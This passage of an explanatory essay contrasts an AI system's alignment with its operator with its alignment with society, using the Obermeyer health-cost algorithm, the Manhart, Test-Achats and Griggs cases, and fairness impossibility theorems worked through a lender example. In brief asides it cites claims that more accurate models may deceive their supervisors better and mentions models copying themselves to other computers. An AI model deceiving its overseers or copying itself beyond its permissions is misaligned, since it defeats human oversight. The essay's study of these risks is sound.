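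The software probably belongs with Ted's screener, at the bottom right of the table. It broke a norm, because most people would agree that equally sick patients should have the same chance of extra care whatever their race. It also seems not to have done what its operator wanted. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and the manufacturer started work on a correction when it learned of the problem. The correction is imperfect evidence, since a company may also correct a product to avoid bad publicity.

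Even an operator who wanted only to save money, with no interest in fairness, had a reason to change the software's target from total costs to avoidable costs. These programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, so a cost-cutter should care about avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs found more of them than the model trained on total costs, and it also selected more Black patients.

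Cutting costs is a reason to remove only part of the bias. Someone who cared only about costs would stop at the model of avoidable costs, whose top group was 21.0% Black, and not go on to the model of chronic conditions, whose top group was 26.7% Black. If society wants the places to go to the sickest patients, the gap between the two models would be purely social misalignment.

Gabriel and Ghazavi cite this study as an example of "social value misalignment". The term is accurate in that the system conflicted with fairness, but it leaves open whether the system also failed its operator.

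### Operators who don't look, and operators who disagree

Korinek and Balwit point out that operators may be unaware of a harm and have too little incentive to find out. Suppose a lender suspects that its model disadvantages one racial group and tells its staff not to check. If the lender would fix the model after seeing the results of a check, we would classify the model as technically misaligned under our question. That seems too lenient on the lender, because it chose not to know.

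The model is technically misaligned, but the decision not to test it is the lender's own conduct, which breaks a norm wherever society expects lenders to check. Another lender might avoid the results because it would keep the model anyway and wants to be able to deny knowing. Since full information would not change that lender's decision, its model is a case of pure social misalignment.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, which returns to the choice between costs and illness as a target, tests a tool called AEquity on the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. It reports that samples this small are enough to identify the least biased target. An operator who skips a check that needs so little data has a poor excuse for not knowing about the bias.

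The question is also harder to apply when several parties share the operator's role. A manufacturer built the health software, and hospitals used it. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this type, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A manufacturer could therefore meet its industry's standard with software that did not serve a hospital that wanted to find its sickest patients. We should ask the question of each party. If only the hospital would want a change, the software is directly aligned with the manufacturer and technically misaligned with the hospital.

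Even one organisation can have several goals. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, a payer (an organisation that covers people's medical bills) describes using algorithms for care management, actuarial work and marketing. Its care managers and actuaries might judge the same score differently.

The information may also be split among several people. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access to care would distort a prediction based on cost. Compliance staff may have lacked the training to audit for this distortion, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of past treatment. Being "fully informed" therefore requires these people to share what they know.

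### What an objective leaves out

The objectives of Mark's recommender and the health software both omitted something important. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses such omissions mathematically. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The machine keeps changing the world to score higher on its objective.

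Their example is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue (r), the quality of engagement (q), the diversity of content (d) and the well-being of the community (w). The total value is

U = r + q + d + w

and because users' attention and space on the screen are limited,

r² + q² + d² + w² ≤ 100.

Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer tells the machine to maximise only r + q. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

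| Stage | r | q | d | w | Machine's objective (r + q) | Total value (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Everybody gains at first, because the system started out neglecting revenue and quality. After the midpoint, the system's score keeps rising, but the total falls and ends lower than it began.

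Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because the machine could cut any remaining diversity and use the freed space to raise revenue.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Their main theorem identifies when it is not. Take any level of total value u, however low. If two conditions hold, then pushing the incomplete objective to its limit brings the total down to u or below:

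- The feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, whatever u is. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on u and on the objective.

The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every incomplete objective. Suppose the total is x + y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 10. A machine that maximises x can keep trading y for x at a one-to-one rate forever, and the total stays at 10. The condition typically holds when returns diminish, so that each extra unit of revenue adds less value or uses up more of everything else.

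The theorem applies directly to the dismayed Mark. He cares about all four attributes, so by his own standards the total falls from 16 to 14.1, and his system is technically misaligned. The indifferent Mark cares only about revenue and quality, so for him the objective omits nothing, and his total rises from 2 to its maximum of 14.1. But if U represents what matters to everyone affected, society's total still falls from 16 to 14.1. The mathematics is the same in both cases, which differ only in whose interests the objective left out.

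The theorem applies to society only in a limited way. It requires a complete function U, which society does not have. People who disagree about how much diversity is worth compared with revenue may also disagree about whether the system has done harm. The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes, whereas companies often revise theirs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the objective as one remedy. They show that if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, a person can keep improving matters by regularly updating the objective to cover whatever she currently cares about most. Another remedy is to make the machine leave attributes omitted from the objective unchanged, which is difficult when nobody has listed them.

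Both remedies work only if the person in charge wants to protect what the objective leaves out. The dismayed Mark would update his objective at the midpoint, but the indifferent Mark would not. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the theorem with other work on limiting how hard a system optimises. Such a limit could also stop the recommender near the midpoint, but the indifferent Mark would lose revenue by accepting it.

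### Whether to call it alignment

Someone could accept all of this and still object to the name "social misalignment". They might argue that "alignment" should mean only that a system tries to do what its operator wants. By that definition, the landlord's system is fully aligned, and the problem is the landlord's racism. They would consider "social misalignment" a new name for ethics and fairness.

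Christiano, whose own definition is this narrow, offers some support for this view. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but thinks many of the problems it would add are likely to need totally different techniques.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) takes the opposite view. It counts an AI system as misaligned whenever its reward function differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans", and describes fairness and bias in machine learning as "fundamentally alignment problems". Two earlier examples support this view: the theorem about omitted attributes describes both kinds of failure, and a single change to the health software's target helped with both.

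Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to research from around 2016 on the risks of highly advanced AI. That concern differs from both obedience to an operator and fairness, so the phrase's history does not settle which of the two it should mean.

The objection is right that pure social misalignment partly needs different techniques. Better engineering can show the landlord how to stop discriminating, but it can't make him want to, so that part of the problem calls for law or social pressure. A narrow definition of alignment does harm only when people take "aligned" to mean "acceptable", which they easily do. Adding the qualifiers "direct" and "social" is an easy way to guard against this mistake.

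### Judging a system by its results

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that we cannot infer misalignment from bad outcomes. Aligned systems can do harm by accident, and misaligned ones don't always do harm. If we work out what people intended only after something has gone wrong, we can describe almost any harm as unintended, and so call almost any bad outcome misalignment.

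Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system might reasonably have counted as aligned, given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, a test based on outcomes would classify the system as misaligned in retrospect. Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known then. We should likewise judge alignment against a target fixed in advance.

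This is a serious problem for definitions that rely only on welfare, because a system's effects may continue for decades, with no obvious point at which to add them up. Definitions based on norms handle it better. The norm against racial discrimination was older than the health software, so nobody had to invent a standard after seeing the unequal scores. The scores were evidence that the software had breached that norm.

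The question of what the operator would want is harder to answer reliably, because any operator can say after a scandal that it never intended the harm. A fair answer needs evidence from before the scandal, such as the system's stated purpose, the tests the operator ordered and its response to early complaints. The health software had a stated purpose, which is one reason to classify it with some confidence.

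Großmann's argument is most persuasive where no norm existed in advance, as with the first use of AI for mass surveillance, because we would have to choose the standard afterwards.

A target can also be vague even when it is fixed in advance. Großmann describes researchers who tried to remove gender bias from a language system. They broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". The instruction to remove bias did not specify which links were stereotypes.

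### When one kind of progress sets back another

The distinction between the two kinds of misalignment matters more because one can fall while the other rises, as in the recommender example. Between the midpoint and the end, every improvement engineers make to the optimiser's performance makes the system better aligned with the indifferent Mark and more harmful to everyone else.

Jha and colleagues argue that such conflicts are common enough to make different notions of alignment compete. For example, reducing "hallucinations", false statements that a language model makes up, limits the spread of misinformation and makes the model more useful. But researchers who worry about AI escaping human control may object, because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation may also be better at deceiving the people who supervise it.

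Improving a model's performance on a task can also have side effects. Jha and colleagues note that a model trained to do better on mathematical tests may make up more facts. They cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which hallucinated more than the earlier GPT-4.5 on the PersonQA test.

They accept that some measures, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, help with several kinds of misalignment. Their argument that the notions conflict is mainly conceptual, and they leave it to future research to measure how often reducing hallucinations makes a model better at scheming.

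Jha and colleagues warn that officials who require an "alignment audit" without saying whether they mean social or technical alignment may get the wrong kind. An official worried about racial bias could receive a report on whether the model can copy itself to other computers.

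## Why an accurate decision rule can still be wrongful discrimination

The health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted spending when its users wanted to know about illness, so giving it a better target to predict helped both Black patients and the care programmes. Other systems make accurate predictions and earn their operators a profit, but many people still call their decisions discriminatory. Anyone who agrees has to explain what is wrong with those decisions without pointing to an error.

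### Statistical discrimination

Statistical discrimination means using a person's group membership to estimate something about her that is hard to observe. The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow wrote the classic accounts in the early 1970s. The employers in their models need not dislike anyone. They want productive workers but can't observe productivity in advance, so they rely on observable traits that correlate with it.

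Phelps imagined an employer who gives applicants a test. The test is noisy, so each score partly reflects luck. Under standard statistical assumptions, the employer's best estimate of an applicant's productivity is a weighted average:

estimate = r × (her score) + (1 − r) × (her group's average)

Here r is the reliability of the test, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Suppose two applicants both score 70, but one belongs to a group that averages 60 and the other to a group that averages 50. If r is 0.6, the estimates are 66 and 62. An employer who hires at 65 and above takes the first applicant and rejects the second, although they did equally well. If r is 0.9, the estimates are 69 and 68, and the employer hires both, because the group average counts for less when the test is more reliable.

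Arrow added that the averages may depend on how employers behave. If employers expect little of a group and give its members poor jobs, those workers gain less from training, so fewer of them train and the low expectation comes true.

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) regards drawing conclusions about individuals from group statistics as universal and often reasonable. If people with more than two credit cards have had more trouble paying their debts, a bank will rate everyone with three cards as riskier, including those who have never missed a payment. Similarly, an employer who knows that women leave leadership jobs earlier than men may pass over a woman who has never considered leaving. Even when such a rule is accurate about groups on average, it misjudges many of their members.

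### The missing premise

The case against an accurate rule starts from three premises that its operator would happily accept:

1. The operator's aim is legitimate.
2. The rule's predictions are accurate.
3. Following the rule serves the aim.

The argument's conclusion, that the rule is wrongful discrimination, doesn't follow from its premises, which taken alone are reasons to adopt the rule. The argument needs a further premise, that treating people worse in this way is wrong even when it accurately serves a legitimate aim. It is difficult to say what "in this way" covers. *What's Wrong with Machine Bias* poses the problem for software used in bail and sentencing: how can well-evidenced judgements wrong people, if many other statistical inferences about people are permissible?

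Everyone belongs to countless groups, and any prediction about a person has to use some of them. If it were wrong to judge an individual by her group, the bank's rule about credit cards would be wrong, and so would charging young drivers more for insurance.

Reliance on irrelevant traits doesn't seem to be what makes discrimination wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a restaurant owner who would lose racist customers if he hired staff of a certain race. Race is relevant to his profits, yet refusing to hire on that basis still seems discriminatory. An employer who picks between applicants by tossing a coin relies on something irrelevant, but we wouldn't call that discrimination.

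The missing premise must therefore single out certain traits or effects. Anti-discrimination law does this by listing protected characteristics. Two courts have had to decide whether accuracy excuses using a listed trait.

### Women's pensions in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran its own pension fund for about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. Mortality tables and its own records showed that the women would live a few years longer on average. Men and women of the same age, seniority and salary received equal monthly pensions, so the average woman's pension cost more. The Department therefore required women to contribute 14.84% more from their pay than men on the same salary.

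In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), both sides accepted that women live longer than men on average. The U.S. Supreme Court still held that charging women more for their pensions violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Title VII protects "any individual", and many women die younger than the average man. Those women had taken home less pay throughout their careers and would get nothing in return. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to penalise someone it doesn't fit.

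The Department argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would subsidise women's pensions. The Court answered that pooling risks always makes the better risks subsidise the worse ones. Unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married workers, and people who eat, drink or smoke to excess may subsidise more temperate people, who tend to collect for more years. The Court thought only habit made one of these subsidies seem less fair than another. It added that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy between races, but that nobody could reasonably read the statute as allowing an employer to pay one race less for that reason.

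The argument about individuals is too broad on its own. It would also rule out a pension surcharge for non-smokers, because some of them die young. The two surcharges differ because Congress put sex, but not smoking, on the list of protected characteristics, and the Court said that fairness between classes was a matter for the legislature. *Manhart* therefore relies on the statute to distinguish them. It comes closest to explaining why sex belongs on the list when it compares sex with race.

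The ruling was also limited. An employer could still set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy the largest pension that sum would buy on the open market. The Court also refused to order refunds, partly because conscientious administrators might well have assumed that a plan like the one it ruled against was lawful.

### Insurance premiums in Europe

A European directive of 2004 required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums, but it let member states exempt proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported them. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared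 the exemption invalid from December 21, 2012.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had argued that men and women present different risks, so their situations are not comparable and insurers may charge them differently. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law in question. The directive was meant to bring in equal insurance premiums for men and women, and an exemption with no end date defeated that purpose. The Court accepted that legislators could introduce equality gradually, and it did not hold that accurate statistics can never justify a difference between the sexes.

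Before the Court ruled, Advocate General Juliane Kokott had urged it to go further in her independent opinion, *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (Kokott, 2010). She argued that work, diet, drugs and exercise all strongly affect how long people live, and that insurers used sex as a substitute for these factors largely because it was easier to record. In her view, neither convenience nor the prospect of higher premiums for some customers could justify direct discrimination. She added that it would plainly be wrong for a health insurer to set premiums by skin colour because the risk of skin cancer varies with it, and she saw no reason to protect people less against sex discrimination than against race discrimination.

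Kokott's point about substitutes is weaker against a modern model, because an insurer might record diet, work and exercise and find that sex still improves the prediction. Hinsch asks why gender should be off limits when it is only one predictor among many. The comparison with race still holds, because most people would object to pricing by skin colour even in a model with a thousand other inputs.

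Equal premiums also leave some people worse off. Hinsch notes that women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average but now pay the same for car insurance. Kokott had accepted that some people would pay more so that others could pay less.

Every government and EU institution that took part in the case defended the exemption, so it is hard to argue that Europeans in 2010 broadly agreed that insurers should ignore sex. By Korinek and Balwit's formal criterion, a Belgian life insurer's pricing system was probably not socially misaligned that year, although using the same system for new policies in 2013 would have been illegal. A system that set prices by skin colour would have been misaligned in both years.

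### When a business reason is enough

Accuracy matters much more when a rule doesn't mention a protected characteristic. The leading American case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971; text on FindLaw). Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly confined Black workers to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other operating department. Since 1955 it had required new employees in the better-paid departments to have a high school diploma, and on the day the Civil Rights Act came into force it also began requiring them to pass two aptitude tests. Existing workers who wanted to transfer needed either a diploma or passing scores.

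These requirements applied to everyone, and the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. But according to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power. Even with good intentions, an employer could not use a rule that shut out Black workers unless it could show "business necessity", meaning that the rule was related to job performance. Duke Power had never seriously studied whether its requirements met that test. White employees without diplomas, hired before the company required them, had continued to do the work well and win promotions.

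Duke Power lost *Griggs* because it couldn't show that its rule predicted job performance, so the case is not an example of an accurate rule being unlawful. The Court stressed that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified applicants because of their minority origins. An employer whose test accurately measured ability to do the job would have had a defence, even if pass rates differed by race. In *Manhart*, the Court refused the pension fund a comparable defence, because Title VII does not let an employer justify charging women more by showing that women cost more.

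Under European law, a neutral rule must be more than accurate. Germany's equal treatment act of 2006, which Hinsch quotes, requires a legitimate aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary". Suppose a fire service hires only people at least 178 centimetres tall, because taller recruits tend to be stronger. Hiring strong firefighters is a legitimate aim, and height predicts strength, so the rule may well be appropriate. But it fails because it isn't necessary. The service could test strength directly, which would be more accurate and would admit strong women who are short.

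The missing premise depends on the type of discrimination. For direct discrimination, it is roughly that nobody may treat a person worse because of a protected characteristic, even if that characteristic predicts the outcome well. For indirect discrimination, it is that nobody may burden a protected group more than a legitimate aim requires. An accurate scorecard that does not use race can satisfy both. A court might have accepted Earnest's college input under an indirect discrimination test if it predicted default and no less harmful input would have done as well. Federal agencies no longer apply such a test to credit.

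Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* that certain clear cases of algorithmic discrimination belong to a third type, distinct from direct and indirect discrimination. In a workplace where every woman is shorter than 178 centimetres and every man is taller, a rule about height would select exactly the same people as a rule about sex, without referring to sex. It seems strange to let accuracy excuse one rule and not the other.

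### Harm

The law specifies which decisions are wrongful but doesn't fully explain why. *Wrongful Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) groups the main philosophical explanations under harm, disrespect and unequal social relations.

Lippert-Rasmussen has argued that discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off, and that the harm matters more when they are already badly off through no fault of their own. Individual refusals may be minor, but many together keep a whole group poor or excluded. This harm-based account applies easily to machines, because a rejected applicant loses the job however the software reached its decision. Indirect discrimination is also wrong on this account, since a neutral rule can add to a group's disadvantage as much as an openly hostile one.

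The harm account's weak point is discrimination that does no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women. She soon finds a better-paid job, nobody learns his motive, and women as a group are no worse off. Most people still think he wronged her. A defender of the harm account can reply that the employer merely has a bad character, or that we do better to follow a strict rule against discrimination than to let employers judge which cases are harmless. Hinsch comes close to the first reply. He thinks that if only one employer refused to hire women, the refusal would be unfair but would lack the specific wrong of discrimination, because the women could easily find work elsewhere.

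This version of the harm account also has trouble explaining rules that protect advantaged groups. For example, European law forbids charging men more for car insurance, although doing so does little to entrench a disadvantage.

### Disrespect and demeaning messages

Eidelson (2015) argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it is disrespectful. Respecting someone as an equal means giving her interests the same weight as other people's when deciding what to do. An employer who fires a woman after discounting her interests because of her sex wrongs her, even if she ends up better off.

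A scorecard can't disrespect anyone in this sense because it doesn't deliberate, but the people who commission it and keep it running do, and they can fail to consider the applicants it rejects. Rubel, Castro and Pham use the term "laundering" one's agency for using algorithms to distance oneself from morally suspect acts. A landlord who buys a program because he expects it to reject Black tenants shows the same disrespect as one who turns them away in person.

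Eidelson does not regard indirect discrimination as discrimination in the same moral sense. He argues that if every policy that leaves a disadvantaged group worse off counted, a government would discriminate whenever it failed to increase school funding. He still thinks there can be good reasons to outlaw such policies, because doing so opens up opportunities. Sophia Moreau replies that imposing an unjustified rule without considering its effects is negligent, and that this negligence is itself a failure to treat other people's interests as equally important.

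*Manhart* is a difficult case for Eidelson's account. The Department charged women what their pensions cost on average, and it is hard to see where its reasoning gave their interests less weight than men's. It treated men who would die early no better than women who would die early, which weakens the reply that it should have cared more about those women.

Deborah Hellman focuses on what a decision publicly expresses. Firing a woman for being a woman sends a demeaning message because employers have long used sex to treat women as inferior. Firing people with three-syllable surnames sends no such message. A demeaning message doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, so a company can send it through software. Eidelson objects that a message by itself may not matter morally. A tourist who uses a foreign word without knowing it is a slur, and hurts nobody, seems to have done nothing wrong.

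Hellman offers a separate explanation of why indirect discrimination is wrong: it compounds an earlier injustice. This fits *Griggs* closely, because the Supreme Court linked the Black workers' lower results to the inferior education they had received in segregated schools. Duke Power did not run the schools, but its diploma rule further disadvantaged their former pupils because of that education.

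### Freedom and equal standing

Moreau thinks that discrimination fails to treat people as equals, and that it can do so in several ways, each of which is enough to wrong a person. It can keep a group socially subordinate, with less power and consideration than others have. It can deny someone a basic good, meaning one she needs to be, and be seen as, a full participant in her society. It can also take away what Moreau calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide where to live or work without having to treat one's race or sex as a drawback each time.

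None of them depends on the decision-maker's attitudes. If lenders' models repeatedly reject a woman because of where she grew up, she may be shut out of owning a home even though nobody involved has a view about her. The account therefore covers both machines and indirect discrimination. It also allows for justification, because a person has no right to deliberative freedom where it would unduly set back other people's interests.

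Critics doubt that these are separate wrongs. People usually have to keep their race in mind when choosing where to live because their group is subordinate, and a good may count as basic because lacking it lowers one's standing. If so, subordination explains all of these wrongs, and we must again ask whether subordination is wrong because it harms people or because it disrespects them.

Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that the main accounts handle indirect and algorithmic discrimination less well than the familiar direct cases, and that the prospects for any single explanation are "bleak". *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination* (Munch and Steglich-Petersen, 2025) proposes a single explanation, that wrongful discriminators are biased. This fits the case of a manager who underrates women. But an accurate rule can only be biased relative to some standard other than accuracy, and the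 missing premise was supposed to supply that standard.

### The objection that nobody is wronged

A critic can find all of these explanations strained and conclude that accurate discrimination wrongs nobody. Phelps's employer applies one formula to every applicant, believes nothing false and bears no one ill will. Making him ignore what he knows will cost him money and may not help the people it is meant to protect. Hinsch cites evidence, which he calls inconclusive, that women are often better credit risks than men. If they are, a lender that ignores gender underrates them.

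Hinsch does not go as far as the critic. He argues that a scoring procedure is fair if its predictions are equally reliable for each group, which is one of several competing measures of fairness. But he adds two requirements, either of which an accurate rule can fail: the burdens on individuals must be proportionate, and the results must fit a just distribution across society.

The restaurant owner is the clearest counterexample to the critic's view. His forecast about his racist customers is correct and his decision is profitable, so on that view he wrongs no one by refusing to hire Black waiters. Few people would accept that. The critic could narrow the view to defend only the use of traits that predict a person's own performance, which would no longer excuse the owner because the waiters would have done the job well.

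But performance can also reflect how others have treated someone. Duke Power's applicants had attended segregated schools, and Arrow's workers had no reason to train. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale on how a credit score can raise a borrower's risk of default by making her loan more expensive. The price the lender charges then helps make its prediction accurate.

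The critic may answer that an employer shouldn't have to pay for bad schools he didn't run. This objection is serious, and the defence of business necessity partly concedes it. But if the employer doesn't bear the loss, it falls on the applicant, who didn't run the schools either. An accurate prediction shows how large the expected loss is, but not who should bear it. Gabriel argues that where AI systems strongly affect people's life chances, as in lending, an operator must justify them with reasons the public could accept, and that its private goals are not enough.

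What those reasons have to show depends on what anti-discrimination rules are for. Gabriel contrasts two views. On the anticlassification view, the rules aim to stop decision-makers from treating people differently because of protected characteristics. On the antisubordination view, they aim to end the inequality in status between groups. An operator who holds the anticlassification view will want to keep race out of its model, while one who holds the antisubordination view may need to include race to find out whom the model disadvantages and correct for it.

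## How a system can meet its objective and still discriminate

An operator who holds the anticlassification view can keep race out of its model and still refuse applicants of one race far more often than those of another. This can happen even if the model is accurate, nobody at the company is prejudiced and every refusal saves money. Whether the result counts as discrimination depends partly on what we measure. Different measures can give very different results, as the example of an invented lender shows.

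### A profitable cut-off

The lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Its model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and puts everyone in one of three bands:

| Chance of repaying | People in group A | People in group B | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 200 | 7.50 |
| 85% | 300 | 300 | 2.50 |
| 70% | 200 | 500 | −5.00 |

The estimates are accurate for both groups. In each group, 85 of every 100 people in the middle band would repay. Statisticians call such a score calibrated.

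The lender earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 40 on a default, so a loan to someone who repays with probability p has an expected profit of 50p − 40, which is positive only when p is above 80%. The lender approves the top two bands, refuses the lowest and makes 6,750. No other way of using these scores would make more, so the system is directly aligned if profit is all the lender wants.

The lender approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.625.

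The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), enforces federal law against job discrimination. Under its guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller gaps can also count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and larger gaps may not count if they are based on too few people to be reliable. An employer can still defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it is related to the job, which Duke Power failed to do. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how these existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI.

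The guidelines cover only jobs, but the same calculation works for loans. A lender held to the same standard would fail, because 0.625 is below 0.8.

The yardstick compares approvals, and comparing refusals can give a very different picture. If a lender approved 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio would be 0.97, which looks almost equal. But the lender would be refusing the second group two and a half times as often as the first, the same disparity as when our lender refuses 20% of A and 50% of B.

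The guidelines may not last. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that they are unconstitutional, arguing that they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers to make decisions based on race. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

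### Several measures of equality

The approval rate is only one thing that could be equal between the groups. If the scores are accurate, we can also work out how many people in each group would repay a loan. In group A, 870 people would repay, with 475 in the top band, 255 in the middle and 140 in the lowest. In group B, 795 would repay, with 190, 255 and 350 in the same bands. The rest of each group would default.

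| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored at 85% who would repay | 85% | 85% |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 30% | 30% |
| Approved applicants who will repay | 91% | 89% |
| All applicants approved | 80% | 50% |
| People who would repay but are refused | 16% | 44% |
| People who would default but are approved | 54% | 27% |

The lender can defend itself with the top two rows, which show that it treats a score of 85% the same way in both groups and that its refusals are equally well founded in both. An applicant from B who would have repaid has good reason to care more about the fifth row. She has a 44% chance of being turned away, compared with 16% for an equally reliable applicant from A.

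A real lender would find the fifth row hard to check because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can estimate the figure from its scores, but the estimate is reliable only if the scores are accurate for people unlike its past borrowers. It could also lend to a few randomly chosen applicants from the lowest band and see who repays.

The same disagreement arose over COMPAS, a score of how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high risk as White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants from Broward County,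 Florida, and found that both were right. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and at the cut-off ProPublica used, a high-risk rating predicted reoffending about equally well in the two groups. The error rates still differed widely, and they also differed at the stricter cut-off some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

### Why the measures conflict

A better programmer could not have fixed this. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions that we might want a score to meet:

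- Calibration: in each group, a score of 85% means that 85% of people with that score will repay.
- Balance among repayers: people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance among defaulters: people who would default have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups repay at the same overall rate. Our lender shows why. Suppose that the average score is y among repayers and x among defaulters, in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of people in it who would repay, which gives one equation for A and one for B:

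870y + 130x = 870

795y + 205x = 795

Rearranging them gives x = 6.69(1 − y) for A and x = 3.88(1 − y) for B. Both equations can hold only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter scores zero. The lender's scores are far from this. Repayers average 88% in A and 81% in B, while defaulters average 80% in A and just under 75% in B.

If the two groups had the same repayment rate, the equations would be identical, and many values of x and y would satisfy them. A score could then meet all three conditions, but it wouldn't necessarily do so. To prove that the conditions are compatible in this case, Kleinberg and colleagues use a score that gives everyone the same number, which is useless to a lender. They also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts repayment almost perfectly or the groups have nearly equal repayment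 rates.

Chouldechova proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Let p be the share of a group that would default, v the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and m the share of defaulters whom the lender approves by mistake. The share of repayers whom it refuses is then

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).

The lender therefore refuses 0.149 × 2.33 × 0.462, or 16%, of the repayers in A and 0.258 × 2.33 × 0.732, or 44%, of those in B. The middle factor is the same because refusals are equally reliable in both groups. Even if m were the same too, the lender would have to refuse a larger share of B's repayers, because B's higher default rate makes p / (1 − p) larger. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years, so a rating that was equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

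When the groups differ, the formula allows both of the lender's error rates to be equal across groups only if every refused applicant would have defaulted. In that case v is 1 and the lender refuses no repayers in either group, though it still approves some defaulters. No ordinary lender knows enough about its applicants to refuse only those who would default.

Forcing one error rate to match across groups makes the other worse. Suppose the lender approves 317 more people from B's lowest band, so that it refuses 16% of repayers in both groups. It then approves 73% of B's defaulters and 54% of A's, which reverses the old gap, and its profit falls by 1,585. The lender could equalise both error rates by approving everyone, since it would refuse no repayers and approve all defaulters. That would more than halve its profit, to 3,250.

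Neither result shows which measure matters most. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one, but they give a good reason for wanting calibration. If people in B with a score of 85% repaid only 75% of the time, a lender that noticed would want to refuse them while approving people from A with the same score. Calibration removes that incentive because people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups.

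But calibration is a weak protection on its own. Suppose the lender stopped sorting group B into bands and gave all 1,000 people the group's average score, 79.5%. This score would be perfectly calibrated, but it would fall just under the cut-off, so the lender would refuse everyone in B, including the 200 people with a 95% chance of repaying. A lender hostile to B could do this on purpose, lose 2,250 in profit and truthfully report that its scores were calibrated for both groups.

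The conflict also makes it harder to define social misalignment as contradicting what people broadly agree on. Nearly everyone agrees that lenders should not discriminate, but there is much less agreement on whether that means equal approval rates, equal error rates or scores that mean the same thing for everyone. A lender usually has to fail at least one of these. Even so, the lender that gave everyone in B the same score broke a norm by any reasonable standard, because it discarded information in order to exclude a group.

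### Leaving out the protected characteristic

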